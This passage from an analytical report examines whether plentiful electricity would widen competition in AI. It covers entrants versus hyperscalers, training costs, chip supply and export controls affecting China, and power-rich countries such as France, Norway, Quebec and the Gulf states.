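| Leader: 2 GW of each. Entrant: power for 0.1 GW, chips for 0.3 GW | 2 GW and 0.1 GW | 2 GW and 0.3 GW | Rises from 4.8% to 13% |

The entrant's share rises only if its capacity grows by a larger percentage than the leader's. If the leader grows from 2 GW to 3 GW, the entrant must grow from 0.1 GW to 0.15 GW to keep its 4.8% share.

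A falling share doesn't always hurt the entrant. It still has its 0.1 GW, and if it uses that power to offer legal research or drug design, the leader's growth may not matter much. That growth matters more if the entrant is trying to build a leading model, because better models generally take more computing and the leader now has enough power for a larger training run.

In late 2025, Microsoft was like the leader in the first pair, with chips it couldn't plug in. A neocloud that has chips on order but whose substation is delayed is like the entrant in the second. But a typical small company runs short of money before it runs short of chips or power, because lenders usually want a hyperscaler's backing.

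In its latest quarter, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data centre products to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to neoclouds and AI developers, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026), so hyperscalers accounted for 56% of these sales. If Nvidia provides three-fifths of new computing power and hyperscalers take 80% of the rest, which is a guess, they get roughly 66% of all new computing power across the industry.

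Suppose the hyperscalers start a year with 71% of total capacity, and the total grows 3.4-fold. They end the year with 67.1%. If plentiful power raises the year's additions by 23%, as in the middle case for 2027, and everyone's purchases rise in proportion, they end it with 66.9%. Their share would be 58% if other companies got all the extra capacity, and 72% if the hyperscalers did. Since the other companies have more trouble borrowing, the hyperscalers' share would probably be nearer 72% than 58%.

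Ownership figures also overstate how widely computing power is spread. Much of the computing power neoclouds buy ends up serving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft, so a neocloud's growth may add another company that rents out computing power but no new AI developer.

### What an entrant would still lack

A developer has to pay for training before it can sell anything, and the cost is the same however many customers the model gets. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that computing costs for leading models grow about threefold a year. If that trend held, a leading model in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion to train. Electricity is about 7% of a data centre's costs, so free power would save a new company less than $300 million of this.

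Developers pay for many experiments as well as the final training run. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and used about half of its computing, worth roughly $8 billion, for research and training. It planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

Fixed costs limit how many developers can survive. If each one needs to spend *F* a year on new models, and all of them together earn *G* from selling AI before paying for that development, the market can support about:

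$$n = \frac{G}{F}$$

If earnings (*G*) were $60 billion and the cost of development (*F*) were $10 billion, both invented figures, the market would have room for six developers. Free electricity would lower *F* to $9.3 billion, which would still leave room for only six. If the cost of development then tripled while earnings doubled, the market would have room for four.

Korinek and Vipra think this could push the industry towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve the market more cheaply than several. They add that the market is growing too, and in 2024 they couldn't tell which would grow faster. Revenue has since grown rapidly, with Anthropic's annualized revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That growth makes room for more than one developer, but most of the money goes to companies that already have a leading model.

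Investors also prefer those companies. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record. At $60 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 1.35 GW of data centres. A start-up that raised $1 billion, a very large sum for most start-ups, could build about 17 MW.

Money doesn't guarantee prompt delivery of chips either. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Google's chips are the main alternative, and larger companies are reserving those as well. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to Google's chips and that OpenAI plans to buy some. Both companies depend for part of their supply on Google, whose models compete with theirs.

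Skilled researchers tend to join companies that have plenty of chips. Korinek and Vipra find that developers use access to computing to recruit, and that new companies often have to pay extra to hire people away from the leaders. The leaders can also hire a start-up's team without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own models, and agreed to a $650 million licensing deal with the remaining company. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

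Data gives some large companies another advantage. Google can train on YouTube videos and Meta on Facebook posts, while other owners of data have been denying developers access. By one count, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can use existing models to write new training material, but that takes more computing. The economist Joshua Gans separates the market for training data from the market for data that customers supply when they use a model (Gans, in *Is market power in AI inevitable?*). The distinction matters for a new company because a hospital or factory with good records can supply data that a small developer lacks. Gans has also shown that learning from users can help companies that are behind, if each additional batch of data adds much less than the one before.

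A new company with a good model then has to find customers. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that people already use, and many people never try a second chatbot. Leading developers may also extend their lead by using their best models internally to write code and speed up research on the next ones. More computing power would strengthen this advantage for whichever companies got it.

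Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, shows how far a new company can get with money alone. It began in March 2023 and had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months. The power shortage hardly slowed it, because it could rent gas turbines. Korinek and Vipra concluded from its rise that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. But by May 2026 the company had agreed to rent out all of its first Colossus data centre, and part of the second, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025. SpaceXAI did this despite having power, chips and a good model, presumably because Anthropic had more paying customers to serve.

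### Who would collect the gains

When one input stops being scarce, the owners of the next scarce input can usually raise their prices. Suppose a company will pay up to $60 billion for a 1 GW data centre, including $5 billion for an on-site gas plant. If grid power becomes easy to get, the company can spend that $5 billion on something else, and so can every other company building data centres. If chip factories can't make more, the companies will bid against each other for the same chips until much of the $5 billion goes to chip suppliers. For IT hardware that costs $30 billion per gigawatt, that would be a price rise of up to 17%.

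Plentiful power would hurt the owners of sites that already have it. A former Bitcoin mine with a large grid connection is valuable today mainly because a new connection takes years, and the site's price would fall if anyone could get a connection within months.

Suppliers already charge a lot for scarce chips. Nvidia's profit margin is about 75%, roughly 20 percentage points above its nearest rival's, 财联社 reports. TSMC raised wafer prices by more than 5% when its production lines for some of the most advanced chips were full, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC. That is a small increase for a company with so little competition, and it could probably have charged more.

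A supplier that charges less than buyers would pay has to choose who gets the chips. This could help smaller companies. As Tunguz points out, hyperscalers, unlike neoclouds, design chips to replace Nvidia's, so Nvidia has good reason to keep neoclouds in business. But neoclouds need help with financing, and Nvidia has tightened its terms. The combined share of Nvidia's data centre sales going to neoclouds and AI developers fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in the latest quarter, though one quarter's small change may have other causes.

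Competition among chip designers would help too. About 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs, many for running models rather than training them. AMD's data centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter. Smaller rivals were starting to win over some customers by November, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*. But most of these designs need advanced factories, and many need the same scarce memory. Until factories expand, stronger competition with Nvidia could shift profits to TSMC and the memory makers without producing many more chips.

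Customers would gain most if chip production grew along with power. Data centre owners would then compete to fill their new buildings, and the hourly rent for chips would fall. How much start-ups benefit therefore depends largely on how soon new chip factories open. The first of the new cleanrooms is due in 2027.

### Other ways for small companies to compete

A company can use a leading model without training one. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models and adapt them. In its May newsletter, Epoch AI said that open models from developers such as DeepSeek were not far behind in quality and that demand for them might be surging. Cheaper and more plentiful computing directly benefits companies that run these models.

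Open models make it easier to sell AI services, but someone still has to pay to train them. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising. Korinek and Vipra argue that it also had little choice, since its first Llama model wasn't good enough to sell. A developer whose models catch up with the best may decide to charge for them, so the supply of good free models would depend on whether companies kept releasing them.

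Falling prices have a similar effect. OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% within 20 months of releasing GPT-4. Small companies can now build products that would have been too expensive to run a few years ago. The price drop has helped them more than free electricity could, but it also makes the leading developers' products cheaper, and it doesn't cover the cost of the next training run.

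New cloud companies have made some progress against the established ones. By Haranas's figures, SpaceX has 3% of the cloud market, and Anthropic and CoreWeave have 2% each. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge or sell. Plentiful power would let the newcomers build faster, but it would also help Amazon, which can borrow more cheaply.

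Perault agrees that more energy would be "insufficient on its own" to make AI competitive and proposes several other policies. One is to let start-ups buy power together. Twenty companies that each needed 5 MW could jointly sign the 100 MW contract described earlier. The power company would lose less if one of them failed, but someone would have to cover that company's share. If the other members had to, the strongest start-ups would have little reason to join. A government guarantee would solve that, at a cost to taxpayers. Joint buying would mostly help small cloud companies, since other start-ups rent their computing and might gain more from renting chips together.

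Perault also wants large users to pay for the grid upgrades they cause, so that a start-up doesn't subsidise its competitors through its electricity bill. That seems fair, but it would change competition very little. Upgrades on the scale of those in Virginia would make up less than 2% of the yearly costs of a hyperscaler's data centre, and electricity is a small expense for most start-ups. A small cloud company building its own site would have to pay for its upgrades too.

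Flexible connections are more promising because they may favor small companies. Perault suggests paying start-ups to pause less urgent work when the grid is strained. The payments would be small, but agreeing to pause could also get a company connected years earlier. A start-up training its first model has few customers who would be affected by a pause, whereas Microsoft has promised continuous service to thousands of businesses.

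Governments could also provide computing directly. Perault proposes a national institute that would give start-ups, researchers and non-profit groups access to computing power, data and tools for testing models. At $60 billion per gigawatt, a public data centre of 100 MW would cost about $6 billion. It could support a great deal of research and many small models, but not a rival to OpenAI, which expects its capacity to pass 10 GW in 2027, about a hundred times as much.

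Competition law addresses some of these problems more directly than energy policy does. Korinek and Vipra suggest that regulators scrutinize exclusive deals between cloud companies and AI developers, and takeovers of start-ups. They also discuss rules like those for electricity utilities, which must offer similar customers the same terms. They discuss such rules for access to AI models, but a regulator could apply the same principle to cloud computing. Microsoft would then have to divide scarce computing capacity between Copilot and its Azure customers instead of serving Copilot first.

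Such a rule has drawbacks. A company that can't put its own products first has less reason to build data centres, and combining a cloud business with an AI developer can lower prices by removing one company's markup. The rule would matter less if computing were plentiful. A cloud company with idle chips loses money by turning customers away, so it has a strong reason to serve even a start-up that competes with it.

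## Countries with plentiful power

So far, AI computing power mostly hasn't gathered in countries with plenty of electricity, as it would if electricity were the main limit on AI. China added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Yet since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining 18% has gone to all other countries, including France, Norway, Iceland, Canada and the Gulf states, which all have cheap or surplus power.

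This is a rough test, because these countries also differ in capital, regulation, distance from customers and access to American chips. A country with spare power and few chips shows that power alone is not enough to attract AI, but not how much AI the United States would gain from more power. The data are also uneven. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as minimums and leaves China out of its projection to 2030, because too little is known about Chinese plans.

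### China's power supply

China's National Energy Administration recorded 315.07 GW of new solar capacity and 119.33 GW of new wind in 2025, according to pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Together these match the often-quoted total of 434 GW. Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity* gives a slightly lower solar figure, 311 GW, and puts total new capacity at 543 GW. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 53 GW of new large power plants and batteries in the same year. Because the 543 GW includes rooftop solar and the US figure doesn't, the true ratio is somewhat below ten to one.

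Capacity figures also overstate how much electricity wind and solar supply. In 2025 they made up 47.3% of China's capacity but supplied only 22% of its electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). China used a little over 10,000 TWh that year, so 22% is about 2,200 TWh. Its wind and solar capacity averaged roughly 1,620 GW over the year, so they ran at about 15.5% of their maximum output. At that rate, the 434 GW added in 2025 will supply an average of 67 GW. Factories, homes and electric cars will use most of this, but it is more than twice the 30 GW that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need at full power.

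*Why China's solar boom is slowing down* (Patel, 2026) reports that China added 56% less solar capacity in March 2026 than a year earlier, and 79% less in April. The drop is partly because spring 2025 was unusually busy, as developers hurried to finish projects before new pricing rules took effect. Carbon Brief's *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ for renewables mean for climate change?* reports that the government's target for 2030 is 2,800 GW of wind and solar. Reaching it would take about 190 GW a year, less than half the 2025 rate. However, China met its previous target six years early, so the new one may be low.

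China also has more spare firm power than the United States. Leaving out wind and solar, its plants have a capacity of about 2,050 GW, while demand peaked at around 1,500 GW in the summer of 2025. That margin of more than a third isn't directly comparable with PJM's 14.4%, because PJM first discounts each plant for breakdowns. A drought can leave China's hydropower provinces short of power. Still, a new data centre in China is much less likely to wait for a new power plant.

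Figures on how long Chinese data centres wait for a grid connection are scarce, but one site gives a rough idea. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, started clearing land at Horinger in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The site therefore had power within 20 months, while some American grid connections take four to seven years. Builders in the United States have matched Huawei's speed by burning gas on site. China's electricity is also about 40% cheaper in ChinaTalk's comparison of data centre costs.

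### Where China's chips come from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the AI computing power that Chinese companies get from all sources. It gives the total in H100 equivalents, based on operations per second.

| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 |
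| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million |

The total of about 2.8 million is about 14% of the 20 million that ChinaTalk uses for the whole world. Without the rented chips, the share is 9%, close to Epoch AI's 10%. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million. But the plausible range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, mainly because the customers of smugglers and cloud companies aren't public. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

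All the chips inside China would need about 5 GW, including cooling, even if they were as inefficient as Huawei's at Horinger. That is less than 0.5% of the country's average electricity use, so a lack of power can't be what limits China's share.

American export controls are a large part of the explanation. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as the banned chips but had slower connections. A year later the United States banned those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H200's computing speed but plenty of memory bandwidth, which suits it to running models rather than training them. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped sales in April 2025.

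The US then loosened its policy, but few chips reached China. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing H200 licences case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Beijing was now an obstacle too. Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

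*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August, but that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, about 2% of its data centre sales, and then stopped shipping them. So China's chip shortage is now partly its own choice. Its government apparently prefers a few years with fewer chips to long-term dependence on Nvidia.

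In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, the largest item in ChinaTalk's table. A new rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, and linked data centres count as one.

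The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though some American-owned buyers are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If the government enforces the rule strictly and grants few licences, Chinese companies could lose more than a third of their computing power without any change in their electricity supply.

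### Why China can't simply make more

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei will therefore make about a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as fast, so their total computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies make little of it, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of Korean memory. It has probably switched to a slower kind of memory that is easier to get for half of this year's chips. Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

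Processors are less scarce than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, could produce tens of millions of processor dies a year if it gave all its most advanced production lines to Huawei. But those dies are weaker than Nvidia's because export controls keep SMIC from buying the machines that print the smallest circuits. As a result, SMIC fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030.

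The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei even further behind, saying that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia sells this year. But even a 26-fold gap would take until 2031 to close if Huawei's output doubled every year and Nvidia's stopped growing today.

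### Matching Colossus 2 in Inner Mongolia

Huawei would need about 14 sites like Horinger to match the computing power of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100 equivalents, 170 MW of IT power and a construction cost of $6.4 billion. Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, so Colossus 2 must have about 1.16 million H100 equivalents. In June, Epoch AI estimated the Memphis site's power at about 950 MW.

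| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 81,000 | 1.16 million |
| IT power | 170 MW | 950 MW |
| H100 equivalents per MW | 476 | About 1,220 |
| Electricity per H100 equivalent, per year | 14,900 kWh | 5,800 kWh |
| Cost of that electricity | $745 | $485 |

The electricity figures use the same load, overhead and American price as Epoch AI's model data centre, and the Chinese site pays 40% less.

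Cheap power makes up for only some of the inefficiency. Horinger uses about 2.6 times as much electricity for the same computing, so its power would have to cost about 3.3 cents for the two bills to match. ChinaTalk found a smaller gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's older GB200, and China's lower power price almost made up for it. Colossus 2 may also have added power since June, which would make it look less efficient than it does here. As a check, the world's AI chips provided over 15 million H100 equivalents on a little over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If that power is for the chips alone, the average is around 860 H100 equivalents per megawatt of IT power, still nearly twice Horinger's.

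The $260 difference hardly matters, because Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100 equivalent to build. Free electricity would save less than 1% of that each year.

The quantity of power is no obstacle either. To match Colossus 2 at Horinger's efficiency, Huawei would need:

$$\frac{1{,}160{,}000}{476\ \text{per MW}} \approx 2{,}400\ \text{MW of IT power}$$

With cooling and other overhead, the site would draw about 3.4 GW. Finding that much power for one campus would be very hard in most of the United States. In China, it is about 5% of the average output of one year's new wind and solar farms. But the site would also need all the chips Huawei makes in 16 months.

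The comparison may get worse for China. Horinger's next building, due in early 2028, should add 37,000 H100 equivalents on 135 MW, or only about 270 per megawatt. This measure understates how useful the newer chips will be because it doesn't fully reflect their better memory. Meanwhile, Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation.

### Does energy give China a lasting advantage?

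Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that plentiful power strengthens China's position in AI, together with its researchers, factories and wide use of the technology. He spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies and is now at the Asia Society, a think tank. He notes that China builds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, and says that denying it chips can't offset such strengths. He thinks leading models are becoming a commodity, so the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one with the best model. By his account, the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as export controls tightened.

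Anthropic's *2028* (2026) agrees that China has "abundant and cheap energy" but argues that the country lacks the chips to use it and the revenue to buy them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from tighter controls. It thinks Chinese models have stayed close partly through smuggled and rented chips and partly through distillation (training a model on a better model's outputs). Graylin replies that nearly all developers use distillation, including American developers on each other's models.

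The narrow gap between models is evidence that a country can do well with much less computing. It is weaker evidence about energy, since electricity didn't narrow the gap under either explanation. Serving a hundred million daily users also takes a lot of chips, even if the model is free to download. China's leading AI companies have so far earned little from their large audiences. The top six together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

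The two sides disagree less about the 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that chips will decide the contest in 2027 and 2028, because the need for energy depends on the supply of chips. But it says China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s. By then China might make large numbers of good chips, though the authors think strict controls on chipmaking equipment could delay this until late in the decade. Power may also be scarcer in the United States by then, if Horton is right.

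The stronger argument is that chips will matter more than power for the next few years. Plentiful power would increase the computing that companies install worldwide in 2027 by at most about a quarter, while the United States has seven times as much computing as China. China's energy would become more valuable if its chip industry caught up, and could do so much sooner if Washington and Beijing both let the chip trade resume. CFR calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. China could probably find the electricity to run them within months.

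### France, Norway, Iceland, Quebec and the Gulf

Countries that can buy American chips are a fairer test of the effect of plentiful power, and France is the best example. It generates more electricity than it uses, about two-thirds of it in nuclear plants. In 2024 it exported a record 89 TWh more than it imported. That is an average of 10 GW, a third of what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. The state-owned power company EDF has offered developers land beside its plants with 2 GW of grid connections. At a Paris summit in February 2025, investors promised €109 billion for French AI, much of it for data centres. Plentiful power has attracted developers, but two years after France's surplus returned, most of the planned capacity had not been built.

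The table gives the best-known projects, as their backers announced them.

| Place | AI capacity | Builder or owner | Whose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, near Paris | Up to 1.4 GW, starting in 2028 | MGX of Abu Dhabi, the French state bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia | Mistral's and other customers' |
| Norway, Narvik | 230 MW, with room for 290 MW more | Nscale (British) and Aker (Norwegian) | OpenAI's and Microsoft's |
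| Iceland | 57 MW | Crusoe (American), in a building owned by atNorth | Cloud customers' |
| Quebec, Lévis | 142 MW | QScale (Canadian) | Tenants' |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 GW, in a planned 5 GW campus | G42 (Emirati), with OpenAI and Oracle as operators | OpenAI's |
| Saudi Arabia | 500 MW | Humain, owned by the state investment fund | xAI's |

Norway gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower and wind, and prices are especially low in the north because few lines carry power south. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that it would be the first customer of a data center in Narvik, where Nscale and Aker planned to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Microsoft signed a $6.2 billion contract for capacity there two months later. Norway supplies the site, the power and part of the capital, while the chips and the main customers are American.

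Iceland's power is cheap but not plentiful by the standards of AI. Its hydroelectric and geothermal plants generate about 20 TWh a year, an average of 2.3 GW, and aluminium smelters use most of it. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin alone could use as much power as Iceland generates by 2028.

Quebec's government keeps power cheap but rations it to large customers. The public utility, Hydro-Québec, charges large industrial customers roughly half the average American price. Far more companies wanted power than it could supply, so since 2023 the provincial government has decided who gets any new connection of 5 MW or more. Officials weigh jobs and other local benefits, but data centres provide few permanent jobs for the power they use. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all have data centres in the province, but a developer that wants a gigawatt needs the government's approval.

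The Gulf states have cheap gas, sunshine and the capital that most places lack, but they needed US permission to buy the most advanced chips. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Judging by a French project of similar design, such chips need about 2.2 kilowatts each, including supporting equipment, so each company's allowance would use only about 80 MW. For a campus planned at 5 GW, the size of the next licence matters more than the next power plant. The November 2026 rule keeps the licence requirement for both countries. War is another risk. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't stop the worldwide expansion.

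### Hosting data centres and controlling AI

A country can host a lot of AI computing but have little control over it. The clearest example is Malaysia, where ByteDance uses a large cluster in Johor in a project with the American cloud company Oracle, according to ChinaTalk. Malaysia provides the land and electricity, but the chips are American and the models are Chinese. The US government can now restrict the supply of chips to such a site because of who uses it, even if Malaysia objects.

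Most of the money goes elsewhere too. At American prices, a host country that sells only power gets 5% or 6% of the revenue of the company renting out the chips. It also gets some taxes and rent, and a few hundred permanent jobs. Developers of successful models can earn even more from the same machines than the company renting them out.

Countries that host data centres have some leverage over the operators. A government can tax a data centre, demand a share of its computing for local users or cut off its electricity. But it can cut off the electricity only once, because no one would build there again. The country that licenses the chips has more leverage, since operators replace them every few years.

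The Gulf states are trying to become owners of AI companies as well as hosts for their data centres. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, so the emirate will share in their profits wherever their data centres are, but its stakes are too small to give it control of their models. The region has its own developers, including Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, but the largest new data centres there are for American developers.

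France has a better chance of controlling some of the AI computing it hosts, because Mistral trains its own models and sells them to European companies and governments. In 2025 Mistral announced its first data centre, south of Paris, with 18,000 Nvidia chips and 40 MW of power. At about 2.5 H100 equivalents per chip, the site would have around 45,000 H100 equivalents, less than 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of that year. France exports enough electricity to run more than a hundred such sites, but Mistral would need tens of billions of dollars and a much larger allocation of Nvidia chips to fill them.
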